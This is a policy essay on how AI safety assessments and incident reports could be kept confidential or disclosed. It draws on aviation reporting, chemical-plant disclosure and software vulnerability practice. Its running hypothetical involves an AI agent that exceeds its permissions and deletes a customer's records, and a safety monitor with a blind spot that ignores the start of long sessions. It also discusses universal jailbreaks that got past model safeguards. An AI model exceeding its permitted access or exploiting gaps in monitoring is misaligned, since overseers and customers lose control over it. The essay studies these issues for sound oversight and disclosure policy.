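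When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, its policy says they must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. The people who conduct the review, and their managers, may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Their organisation's revenue and reputation also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" leaves room for evaluators that are far from independent, such as one that gets half its income from AI developers. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften its criticism if it wants access to the next model.

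Illinois's law has a similar weakness because it lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Either arrangement would be stronger if a regulator assigned the reviewer, or at least approved a list of reviewers, as Kolt and colleagues suggest for auditors. The developer could still pay, as long as it could not switch to a more lenient reviewer the following year.

Under the policy, Anthropic's reviewers must protect confidential information but may publish other concerns, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They are asked whether the company's stated reasons for its redactions are sound, whether it has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing passages affect any disagreement they have with the report. Readers who cannot see a passage can therefore learn that a reviewer disagrees with its removal, though the reviewer cannot order the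 company to restore it.

Reviewers are also limited by what the company gives them, which can be incomplete even if the company hides nothing. Anthropic reported that a fourth cybersecurity incident came to light after it had assembled transcripts of three for METR. METR could not review the fourth because Anthropic had not yet found it.

Elected officials don't fit easily into the three groups of readers either. In a letter to Anthropic about its cybersecurity incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar objected that the company had not given members of Congress information they had requested. Legislators oversee the regulator, so they may need details that the public does not. But few have the technical staff or secure systems that Kolt and colleagues expect of recipients. A law could let them read the full assessment under the regulator's supervision. Without such a law, the company decides whether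 to treat them as part of the government or the public.

A statute could also let an outside body make the final decision on redactions. Larkfield would mark what it wanted to withhold, and a regulator could let it withhold the description of the monitor but not the session length. Larkfield could appeal before publication, and readers could later ask the regulator to reconsider a redaction, for example once Larkfield had repaired the monitor. This would cost more than letting the company decide, and regulators can also be too cautious, but Larkfield would no longer decide whether its own reasons for withholding information were good enough.

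A voluntary scheme cannot offer the same security, because the company can change it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. One revision strengthened outside review by giving the Trust its new powers. Another changed the threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said in its August report that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The board must approve such changes after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish them, but no outsider has to consent.

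## Whether confidentiality brings in fuller reports

Review and redaction apply only to what people have written down. Supporters of confidential reporting argue that people write down more when nobody can use it against them, and their main evidence comes from aviation. *Procedural justice for all*, an article about European civil aviation, attributes this premise to scholars who have long argued that the risk of prosecution deters staff from reporting vital safety information. The United States and Denmark both acted on the premise, but in different ways.

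### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill while approaching Washington, killing 92 people, as Christensen recounts in *Learning from Incidents* (2007). United Airlines had already reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it didn't know what to do with the information.

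The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself. *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post that reproduces the agency's official chronology, dates the programme from 1 May 1975. Pilots and controllers who reported promptly would escape disciplinary action unless the event involved recklessness, a crime, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or an accident. A former director of the later system told AOPA that, despite this offer, the programme received no reports in six months. The FAA also punished pilots, and their union said the agency could not receive the reports.

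In April 1976 NASA took over the collection, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began. A report now goes through four steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else with a safety concern sends NASA an account of what happened. Reporting is voluntary.
2. Specialists read the account. If it points to a hazard that somebody should deal with, they alert the FAA, the manufacturer, the airline or another responsible body.
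3. They remove the names of people and companies, and anything else that could identify the reporter. An airport becomes "ZZZ".
4. NASA puts selected reports in a public online database and discusses some of them in newsletters.

NASA says that by the time it had collected 1.4 million reports, it had issued more than 6,000 alerts and had never exposed a reporter's identity.

A reporter also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the violation in another way, for instance from radar. NASA (2016) lists the conditions for waiving the penalty. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules for an event in the previous five years. The reporter must also prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have known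 about it.

Pilots rely on NASA to keep their names from the FAA when nobody noticed their mistake. If the mistake showed up on a controller's screen, silence would not hide it, so they rely on the waiver instead and have a strong reason to report quickly.

The new system attracted reports immediately. Billings, writing for NASA, counted 1,464 reports and 130 alert bulletins in the first three months. Recipients had responded to 108 of the bulletins and were taking action on 70. By 1997 the system was receiving 32,000 reports a year, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). By 2012 it was receiving more than 60,000 a year, according to NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. Linda Connell, the programme's director at the time, told NBAA that the reports had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical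 stages of a flight. NASA now puts the total number of reports at over two million.

The FAA offered immunity under both the 1975 programme, which failed, and its successor, which succeeded. The main differences were who received the report and whether the FAA could learn the reporter's name, so immunity alone was apparently not enough. Six months is a short trial, and NASA may have explained its programme better, but this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of a separate recipient than anything else in the American record.

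The FAA pays for much of the work through an agreement with NASA, but NASA pays for the director, which NASA (2017) describes as a way to assure independence and confidentiality.

### Reporting inside an airline

American airlines later adapted the idea for their own staff. Under the Aviation Safety Action Programs described in NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, pilots report mistakes to their employer, and the FAA gives them limited immunity. Some of these reports then go to ASRS, as do reports from a similar programme for controllers (NASA, 2021). Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers.

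An airline worker may fear punishment from both the regulator and the employer. Alaska Airlines therefore had a separate reporting scheme for staff without FAA certificates, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) from the Global Aviation Information Network, a joint initiative of industry and government. The airline could promise not to discipline these employees, but it could not guarantee how the FAA would treat a pilot.

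Alaska called its scheme non-punitive, but employees had to report within 24 hours, and managers could still discipline someone for "a series of errors" that showed a general lack of care. The policy defined a series as more than one, so an employee who had already made one mistake might reasonably have hesitated to report another.

### The Danish law of 2001

By 1997, Danish pilots had been filing occurrence reports for years, but nothing protected them from prosecution or kept the reports from the press. That year, the freedom of information act forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal what the reports contained. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen, a director at the authority. Denmark later granted confidentiality by law.

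In 2000 the chairman of the Danish Air Traffic Controllers Association explained on prime-time television what kept people from reporting. Parliament took up the matter and unanimously changed the law the following year. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization, describes the new rules. Pilots, controllers and others must report, the authority may not disclose the reports, and nobody may prosecute reporters on the basis of their reports.

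SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds the conditions, based on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company. Reporters have 72 hours to submit a report. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report can be fined, and breaching confidentiality is an offence.

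The table shows what happened to the number of reports.

| Reports | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers, all events | 15 in the year before the new system | 980 in its first year | GAIN |
| Controllers, losses of separation | 15 | 40–50 | GAIN |
| Pilots, operational events | Level under the old system | More than 75% higher, August 2001 to July 2003 | ICAO |

The first row shows a 65-fold increase, but the two counts cover different ranges of events. All 15 of the earlier reports appear to have been of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of this kind roughly tripled. The other 930 or so later reports described events that controllers had hardly ever reported before, such as deviations from procedure and equipment failures. Many of these were on a list the authority had just issued of events that controllers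 must report. So most of the increase came from controllers reporting more kinds of event, though they might well have ignored the list without the immunity.

The increase lasted. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

But reporting became compulsory at the same time as it became confidential. Naviair also wrote to every controller, held briefings about the law, introduced electronic forms and set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists. It told reporters when it had received their reports and what it had concluded, and it reviewed reported events with groups of controllers twice a year. Nobody can tell from the totals how much each change contributed.

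The rate of reports per 100,000 flight movements is ten times what it was in 2010, according to skeyes' *safety culture*, a page from the annual report of the Belgian air traffic control company. The company attributes a sharp rise in reports to its safety management system and its efforts to promote safety. This is another reason for caution, because good management can apparently bring in many more reports without a dramatic change in the law.

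The fall after 1997 supports the case for confidentiality because better training or easier forms cannot explain it. But it followed the release of individual reports' contents, so it provides little evidence that pilots would object to ASRS's practice of publishing reports after removing their names.

Denmark offers a precedent for publishing little more than totals, though the precedent does not extend to safety assessments. The authority's anonymised annual report to the public consisted mainly of statistics until 2003. After that, it included more analysis and an account of what the authority had done. Supporters of the strong form could fairly point out that reporting flourished while the public saw little beyond statistics.

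### Whether the reports are any fuller

More reports may not mean fuller reports. The best evidence on their content comes from Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007), which describes a two-year study of an unnamed organisation with 1,400 employees, about 400 of whom operated its safety-critical process. At first these operators had to report incidents to their line managers, who usually responded with a reminder, extra coaching or retraining. About six months into the study, the organisation let them report to a confidential safety team made up of fellow operators.

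The number of reports rose, and their content became more relevant and detailed. To the researchers' surprise, operators under the old system had been quite willing to confess to their managers, because a quick admission of human error prevented further questions. One admitted that he had not told the truth about an incident, with the encouragement of his manager, who had assumed the wrong cause. The operator found that version more favourable. Fear of punishment had therefore produced reports that lacked detail and were sometimes false.

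After the change, investigators asked why an action had made sense to the operator at the time. Their reports began to describe conflicting goals and weaknesses in the organisation instead of telling someone to be more careful. In interviews, operators said they had become more willing to report mainly because they could "make a difference", and less because they wouldn't be punished.

The study covered one organisation, and the researchers helped to guide the change they were studying. People may also be more willing to tell an interviewer that they want to improve safety than that they are afraid of their boss. Still, the finding fits the experience of Naviair, where investigators generally had to keep working as controllers. An operator can give a fuller account to someone who knows the job well enough to ask about it.

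Some people withhold information even when reporting is confidential. In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law recognises that staff should not suffer for honest mistakes, 33% said they had withheld or under-reported safety information in their airline's system. The figure in an earlier survey of Australian pilots was 53%. Supporters of legal protection would expect the European figure to be lower, but the two groups differ in other ways, and nobody has established that the law explains the difference.

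### Hospitals

Medicine is a less encouraging precedent. Denmark set up a national reporting system for patient safety in 2004. Like the aviation system, it was compulsory, non-punitive and open to near misses, but researchers estimated that only 4% of incidents reached the database. Dixon and Frase, who studied other sectors, similarly found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They partly blamed the lack of a common national framework.

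For comparison, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Wei and Heim also describe a study of an emergency department in which health workers' reports identified the most new incidents, while patients, families and hospital risk managers identified some that the staff had not reported.

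The difference probably has a lot to do with how easy the event is to notice. A bird strike leaves a mark on the aircraft, and radar records two aircraft that come too close. But a patient who gets worse may have received the wrong dose or may just be very ill, and a promise of immunity can't help a nurse report a mistake that nobody has noticed.

AI incidents are likely to include both kinds. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the developer may never hear about the result. An agent that deletes records leaves logs, which are more like a radar recording, but usually only the developer and perhaps its customer can read them.

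### More reports and fewer accidents

A rise in reports is useful only if it leads to repairs. GAIN treats any increase in reporting as a healthy sign and warns that a lack of reports does not mean an operation is safe. It also gives an estimate that several hundred unreported incidents preceded each major fatal accident, some of which could have revealed the problem in time. The estimate suggests that reports could prevent accidents, but it does not measure how many they have prevented.

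Danish figures on private aviation show how hard this is to measure. Early reports revealed a risk of runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway when it should not. The authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002 and found that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006.

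Christensen reads these figures as a gradual improvement, and the campaign may well have worked. But the jump in 2003 could have happened because the campaign made pilots more likely to report incursions. If so, part of the later fall could be due to pilots losing interest in reporting. Separating changes in reporting from changes in incursions would require an independent count of incursions, for example from the control tower, and the number of flights.

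Accidents are too rare to settle the matter. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare points out that serious events are so rare in very safe industries that a fall in their number can't demonstrate learning. It also cites a review of 58 studies of safety interventions in several industries. The reviewers could hardly show any effect on organisational learning because so many factors were mixed together. The sterile cockpit rule is good evidence that reports can lead to a sensible rule, but nobody knows how many crashes ASRS has prevented.

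### From pilots to AI companies

A pilot decides alone whether to report to NASA, and usually describes something he or she did or saw. AI laws mostly put the duty to report on the company. At Larkfield, the engineer who discovered that the monitor skipped the start of long sessions would tell a manager, the manager would tell a lawyer, and the lawyer would draft the statement for the regulator. Keeping that statement from the public does little to reassure an engineer who is afraid of the manager. It may make the lawyer more forthcoming, but aviation's record provides almost no evidence on that.

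Danish law also compels people in aviation to report, so a duty to report does not by itself make aviation irrelevant. Danish aviation reporting still relies largely on individual pilots, controllers and mechanics. Certified airports, which are organisations, have the same duty, and their reports made up about 1% of the total in 2002. That share is weak evidence of how candid organisations are, because an airport may have less to report than thousands of licence holders.

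Immunity is also worth less to a company than to a pilot. A pilot values immunity from the FAA because the agency could otherwise punish the violation. California's SB 53 mainly penalises breaches of its own rules, so the larger costs of an incident are likely to be lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator can't waive.

A company required to report could behave much like the operators who confessed to their managers. It could admit that an agent exceeded its permissions, say that it had corrected the problem, and hope that nobody asked about the monitor. California's requirement for "a short and plain statement" would allow this. Confidentiality would make that statement fuller only if officials also asked good questions, which takes people who understand how agents and monitors work.

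#### A recipient that does not punish

American pilots trusted NASA more than the FAA, so it seems worth copying the separation between the body that collects reports and the one that enforces rules. Wei and Heim reach a similar conclusion from other industries. They find that few systems combine learning with accountability because the two goals call for opposing designs, and that a voluntary system run by a regulator would fail if the prospect of fines deterred people from reporting. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal.

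Denmark earns trust another way. Its reports go to the aviation regulator, but the law prevents the regulator from using them against the reporter. Moran's bill follows this model for AI companies by barring most enforcement based on an incident report. The SAFE draft is closer to NASA's model, though the industry would run the reporting system.

Under the enacted AI laws, the officials who police the companies either receive the reports, as in Illinois and the EU, or may be shown them, as in California, so the laws do not clearly follow either model. These arrangements make sense if the purpose is to hold companies to account, but they give a company's lawyers little reason to volunteer more than the law requires.

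#### Protection for the engineer

Confidentiality would probably help an engineer more than the company. Engineers have no licence from an AI regulator, so there is no equivalent of the FAA's penalty to waive. They have to fear their employer instead, so the protection would have to stop the employer from punishing someone who promptly reported an honest mistake. The receiving body would also have to keep the engineer's name from both the employer and the public.

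Whistleblower laws serve a different purpose from confidential incident reporting. A whistleblower accuses an organisation of wrongdoing, and NASA (2017) states that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. An engineer who left a network connection open during a test would have no wrongdoing by the laboratory to expose, but other laboratories would still benefit from hearing about the incident.

A developer could start with an internal scheme like those airlines run, and a regulator could set its terms so that a second mistake does not cancel the protection from punishment. Anonymity is harder to provide in small teams. If only three people worked on Larkfield's monitor, the manager could still guess who wrote a report after the engineer's name was removed. Protection from punishment would then matter more than anonymity.

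#### Near misses and feedback

Most aviation safety reports describe events in which nobody was hurt. Denmark defines a reportable occurrence as any irregular circumstance that "has or may have influenced flight safety" without causing an accident or a more serious incident. If Denmark had granted immunity but limited reporting to losses of separation, it would have received 40 or 50 reports from controllers instead of 980.

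The three American states have adopted confidentiality but not a broad duty to report, since only one of their four categories of incident clearly covers events that hurt nobody. A broader duty could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Naviair dealt with this by evaluating every report but fully investigating only the more serious ones.

Reporters also need to see that their reports lead to action. Naviair's controllers discussed each other's incidents using radar replays, and American pilots can read about other pilots' mistakes before making the same ones. An engineer who reported the blind spot and then saw only one more "monitoring failure" in a yearly total would not know whether anyone had acted. Publishing the stories may therefore encourage more reports. With so few leading AI developers, however, the regulator might have to delay some stories or combine several into one to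 protect the source.

In Denmark, if a pilot reports a situation that a controller caused, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. The same rule would suit AI companies and their customers. If a legislature adopted it and the freight company reported its missing records, Larkfield would keep its protection only by filing its own account within the deadline.

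## Whether published detail helps attackers

Confidentiality might make incident reports fuller, but there is also a security argument for it, which would apply even if everyone were already candid. A more accurate description of the blind spot in Larkfield's monitor would be more useful to someone who wanted to exploit it. The strength of this argument depends on whether attackers would use such documents and how much safety the public loses by not seeing them.

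The closest precedent is the American chemical industry. Plant operators must forecast disasters that have never happened, much as AI developers do, and since the 1990s the government has repeatedly changed its policy on who may read about the danger.

### Worst-case analyses of chemical plants

The Clean Air Act requires any plant that holds large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan includes the plant's accident history, its prevention measures, and an off-site consequence analysis, in which the company estimates how far a hypothetical release would spread and how many people live within that distance. By 2000 this requirement covered more than 15,000 plants.

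Congress originally intended all of this information to be public. According to EPA and the Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), EPA thought that rules alone would not guarantee safety, and that informed residents and local officials would work with plants to reduce hazards. It designed an electronic form that it could put on the internet. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack.

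EPA responded by posting the plans without the consequence analyses, but anyone could still request the analyses in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999, Congress exempted them from such requests for at least a year through the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). During that year, the government had to assess the added risk of crime from posting the analyses and the added safety from disclosing them, then write a rule based on both assessments.

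In its *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000), the Department of Justice called the danger that terrorists would try to cause a chemical release "real and credible". It thought the analyses would offer them "one-stop shopping" for the best targets. It considered internet access the most dangerous kind because nobody could check who was reading.

The benefits assessment concluded that disclosure would probably lead to a significant fall in the number and severity of chemical accidents. The public had not yet seen the analyses, so EPA drew on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of chemical emissions from industrial sites. Sites the press had named as the worst polluters cut their emissions significantly more than others did. Critics replied that economic incentives and other regulations explained most of the reductions, and that large polluters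 were not comparable with small ones. EPA answered that even among sites with fairly low emissions, those that received bad press made larger cuts. This answers part of the objection, but people may respond differently to a forecast of a disaster than to a record of real pollution.

Neither assessment put a number on the risk or the benefit, because the agencies had no good basis for estimating how likely an attack or an accident was. No terrorist or criminal had caused a chemical release in the United States, though law enforcement had stopped two recent plots. The agencies still decided against unrestricted publication because a deliberate release could do far more damage than an accidental one, and because posting the analyses would create the danger immediately, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer.

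Critics also pointed out that an attacker could calculate similar figures from public sources. EPA and the Department of Justice agreed, but replied that this took considerable effort and skill, and that nobody had put a comprehensive set of results on the internet. The agencies therefore objected mainly to an anonymous, searchable database, and were willing to let individuals read the same facts on paper.

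### What the public could still learn

The rule that the agencies issued in August 2000 split the information by how much it would help someone choose a target.

| Information | How the public could get it |
|---|---|
| Accident history and prevention measures | Internet |
| Some assumptions behind the analysis, such as wind speed, and the safety systems it took into account | Internet |
| Whether a given address might lie in a plant's danger zone | Internet, telephone or post |
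| How far a release would spread, and the people and places within that distance | On paper, in federal reading rooms and some local offices |

The rule on paper copies was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information*. Anyone who shows photo identification and signs in may read the analyses of up to ten plants a month, wherever in the country the plants are. People can also read the analyses of plants that could affect the area where they live or work. They may take notes but may not make copies. Members of local emergency committees may tell residents what an analysis contains, as long as they don't reproduce the official form.

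The agencies put descriptions of the safety systems online because they would help residents discuss possible improvements with the plant, but withheld estimates of how many people a release could reach. The security argument about AI usually favors the opposite approach, with developers publishing conclusions about how dangerous a model is and withholding how its safeguards work. The difference makes sense because a terrorist choosing among 15,000 plants mainly needs to know which one would do the most damage, while someone misusing a chatbot has only a few leading models to try and mainly needs a way past the safeguards.

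In practice, access was more restricted than the law required. The Sunlight Foundation's *EPA limits chemical accident data citing security concerns* (2010) reports that by 2010 people had to file a freedom of information request even for the parts of a plan that the law did not restrict. One critic told the foundation that access to the consequence analyses was "overly burdensome". EPA concedes in its proposed rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), that even large states have few reading rooms, and that these are generally not close to the communities at risk.

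### The changes since 2017

EPA has reversed itself several times on the information that the 1999 law leaves open:

- In 2017 it told plants to answer any member of the public who asked about their chemical hazards, within 45 days. Most of that year's rule never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).
- In 2019 it withdrew the duty, saying that it had "underweighted security concerns". It cited the Department of Justice's assessment, which was by then 19 years old.
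- In 2024 it restored the duty for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. It also opened the Public Data Tool, a website with most of the unrestricted information.
- In April 2025 it took the website down. The tool had covered nearly 12,000 plants, and the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked EPA to remove it on security grounds, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*.
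- In February 2026 it proposed to write the website into the regulations, without its map, and to let people search only by county or plant name. Plants would no longer have to answer individual requests.

In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane still described the last of these as a proposal, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

The website never contained the consequence analyses, as the campaign coalition Coming Clean (2025) pointed out in a letter to EPA. The recent dispute is therefore about whether the remaining information is also dangerous. Former officials and campaigners disagree about what the Department of Homeland Security thought. Bean and Kolodny, who worked at the department's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, recall concern and even alarm in many parts of the department when EPA required the 2024 disclosures. Truthout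 reports that Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the department had reviewed the rule and raised no concerns about disclosure. Both accounts could be true if worried staff did not persuade the department to object formally.

There is some evidence against the security argument. When EPA restored access in 2024, it cited two studies indicating that available information had not contributed to deliberate attacks, and that the industries the programme now covers had suffered none since the 1970s. However, the government has never made the most sensitive information freely available online, so the absence of attacks doesn't show whether publishing it would have led to any.

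EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, objects that EPA has not substantiated its security concerns about the website. EPA strengthens that objection by saying in its own proposal that the Toxics Release Inventory has put information about plants and chemicals online without increasing the security risk. Removing the map also seems to offer little protection, because an attacker could rebuild it by searching county by county. Without the map, a resident near a county line might overlook a plant on the other side.

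### Publishing flaws after repair

The software industry has argued more about when to publish flaws than about whether to publish them, because a company can usually repair a flaw, whereas a chemical plant can't easily move away from its neighbours.

Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has received reports of flaws, helped the affected companies repair them, and then published advisories. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the researcher who found the flaw waits a few months before publishing and may privately warn other affected companies in the meantime. This gives the company time to protect its customers but doesn't let it suppress the finding.

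A deadline also gives the company a reason to hurry, because attackers will learn about the flaw when the researcher publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some researchers publish without permission to force a quick fix, but they don't measure how much faster companies work under a deadline. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, and both men have tried to report jailbreaks, so they have direct experience of the problem and a stake in how developers treat people like them.

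In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, to the company now called SpaceXAI. His message included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, though one case can't show how often this happens. He had little leverage because publishing the jailbreak could have helped people build weapons.

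OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether participants may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. If they may not, the secrecy leaves that developer's users exposed.

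Anthropic treats cyberattacks differently. It lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model without signing such an agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing. The company set up this channel after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut off access to the model within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risk does. The type of harm may also matter, because a company can often repair software after an attack, while instructions for a weapon cannot be recalled once they are released.

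The software model also relies on quick repairs. Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If Google is right, a few months' silence may be too short. If anyone can download a model's weights, no waiting period is long enough to repair every copy, because the developer can't change copies people already have.

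### Sorting the contents of an assessment

The two precedents support withholding particular details, some permanently and others until a repair. They do not support withholding an entire assessment.

| Part of the assessment | What an attacker could learn | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions and thresholds | At most, which model to try | All of them, at release |
| Test scores and conditions | Usually little | Overall scores, the number of tests and their limits |
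| Test materials | For weapons, possibly the dangerous information itself | The grading standard and harmless examples |
| Known weaknesses in safeguards | How to get past them | That a serious weakness exists; the details after repair |

#### Conclusions and thresholds

An attacker might take OpenAI's "critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra as a recommendation, but developers advertise their models' abilities anyway. Anthropic's revised risk estimates were even less useful to an attacker. A ranking of models by how well they help with biological weapons would be more sensitive, as the chemical database would have been. But there are so few leading models that a ranking would not save an attacker much searching. A developer could still state whether its own model had crossed a threshold without ranking it against others.

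#### Scores and test conditions

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using simple techniques that were already public. Readers learn that the safeguards were weak, but an attacker still has to work out which combinations of techniques succeed. Larkfield's eight failures in 400 tasks are safe to publish for the same reason.

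Publishing scores for weapons tests needs more care, because a table showing which stages of weapon-making a model helped with could guide an attacker towards the useful questions. Giving the details to the government and the thresholds to the public, as Bowen and colleagues propose, seems sensible here.

The length of Larkfield's test sessions is harder to justify publishing than the scores, because an attacker who knew that no test lasted more than an hour might guess that the monitor was weaker on long jobs. But any customer can run a long job, so a competent attacker would probably try one anyway. Publishing the limit therefore helps customers more than attackers, because an honest customer would otherwise have no reason to suspect a problem.

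#### Test materials

The prompts and answers from a weapons test may contain the information that the safeguards are meant to block. No fix would make them safe to publish, so security justifies withholding them indefinitely. For Larkfield's coding tasks, the stronger reason for secrecy is that a developer could train its model to pass them if they were published, which would make them useless as tests.

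Readers can understand a result without seeing the materials if they know how the developer graded it. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish standards detailed enough for an expert to judge whether a finding qualifies as severe. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed delay has passed.

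#### Known weaknesses

The security argument for secrecy is strongest while a weakness still exists and much weaker once it is repaired. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters on its contractors' platforms about four months after the failure ended, and could hardly have announced the gap safely while it was open. But the company's bounty terms require the same secrecy for resolved jailbreaks as for live ones. Security alone justifies this only if the jailbreak still works on another model or reveals dangerous information.

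Some information about a weakness can be published safely even before it is repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and how long each developer took to repair them. Unlike the anonymised totals in the state laws, these figures would show customers which developers leave serious weaknesses open, without explaining how to exploit them.

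Larkfield could also warn its customers before it repaired the monitor. If it told them not to run the agent for more than an hour at a time, the freight company could protect its records that night. An attacker might suspect a problem with long jobs but would still not know that the monitor ignored the start of each session.

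## What totals can show when few companies report

An attacker can do very little with a yearly total because it contains no information about how any safeguard works. This favours publishing totals if they also inform honest readers, which depends largely on how many companies and incidents they cover.

NASA receives tens of thousands of aviation reports each year, so the total can't identify any one pilot, and a 10% change from one year to the next would be far too large to be chance. By contrast, perhaps five or ten frontier developers would report AI incidents, and one of them might account for most of the total. New York plans to publish a list of the large developers, so readers will know which companies the incidents might have come from. The counts may also be very small, at least under definitions as narrow as California's. The examples below use invented numbers to show the consequences.

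### Working out a rival's figure

Suppose three developers report 14, 5 and 1 incidents, and the regulator publishes only the total of 20. The company with 5 incidents can subtract its own count and learn that the largest had at most 15. The true figure is 14, so that estimate is about 7% too high. The smallest company's estimate, by the same method, is 19, which is 36% too high.

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish the turnover of a small industry, and many of them use the p% rule. As sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), defines it, an office withholds a total if the contributions of all but the two largest companies add up to less than p% of the largest contribution. In the example, the remaining company contributed 1 incident, and 10% of 14 is 1.4, so an office that set p at 10 would withhold the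 total. If the smallest company had reported 2 incidents, the office could have published the new total of 21.

A simpler rule that requires a minimum number of companies, usually three, would have allowed the total of 20 incidents to be published. A regulator could make a worse mistake by applying the minimum to incidents instead of companies, because 20 incidents would easily meet it even though one company had 14 of them.

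sdcTools warns that offices must keep the value of p secret, and the total of 21 shows why. The second company would subtract its 5 and conclude that the largest had at most 16. If it also knew that p was 10, it could work out that the office would have suppressed the total had the largest company reported 15 or 16. Its upper limit would then be 14, which is exactly right. A regulator that has to explain its methods in public may find it difficult to keep such a number to itself.

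Withholding one figure is often not enough either. If the regulator publishes a total of 20 incidents, 12 of them at customers, anyone can calculate that the missing figure for internal incidents is 8. The regulator would also have to withhold a second figure, which statisticians call secondary suppression. California, New York and Illinois will collect reports on the same four categories of incident, so readers may be able to subtract one state's figures from another's unless the states coordinate what they withhold.

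Companies that publish their own figures can also weaken the anonymity of others. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* gives the example of a total for 100 companies, 99 of which have to publish their own figures because they are on the stock market. Anyone can then subtract those figures from the total to find the last company's. If a total covered five developers and four of them published full counts of their incidents, the fifth's count would be revealed in the same way.

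sdcTools points out that a company that expects a competitor to discover its figure may refuse to answer the next survey or, if it has to answer, give false information. A regulator that promised confidentiality to get candid answers could therefore lose them by publishing an unsafe total. Some developers may not mind their figure being discovered, since a count of incidents reveals less than an account of what went wrong.

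### Telling a trend from chance

Suppose the total rises from 4 incidents one year to 8 the next. If the underlying rate was the same in both years, each of the 12 incidents was equally likely to happen in either year, so the split is like 12 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of eight or more landing in the second year is 794 in 4,096, or about 19%. A newspaper could correctly report that the count had doubled, but this would be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous.

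A rise from 4 incidents to 8 doesn't show that the rate stayed the same either, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of nearly half to a ninefold rise. If the underlying rate had not changed, the second year would need at least 12 incidents for the chance of so large a rise to fall below 5%. With ten times as many incidents, a rise from 40 to 80 would have a chance of less than one in 1,000.

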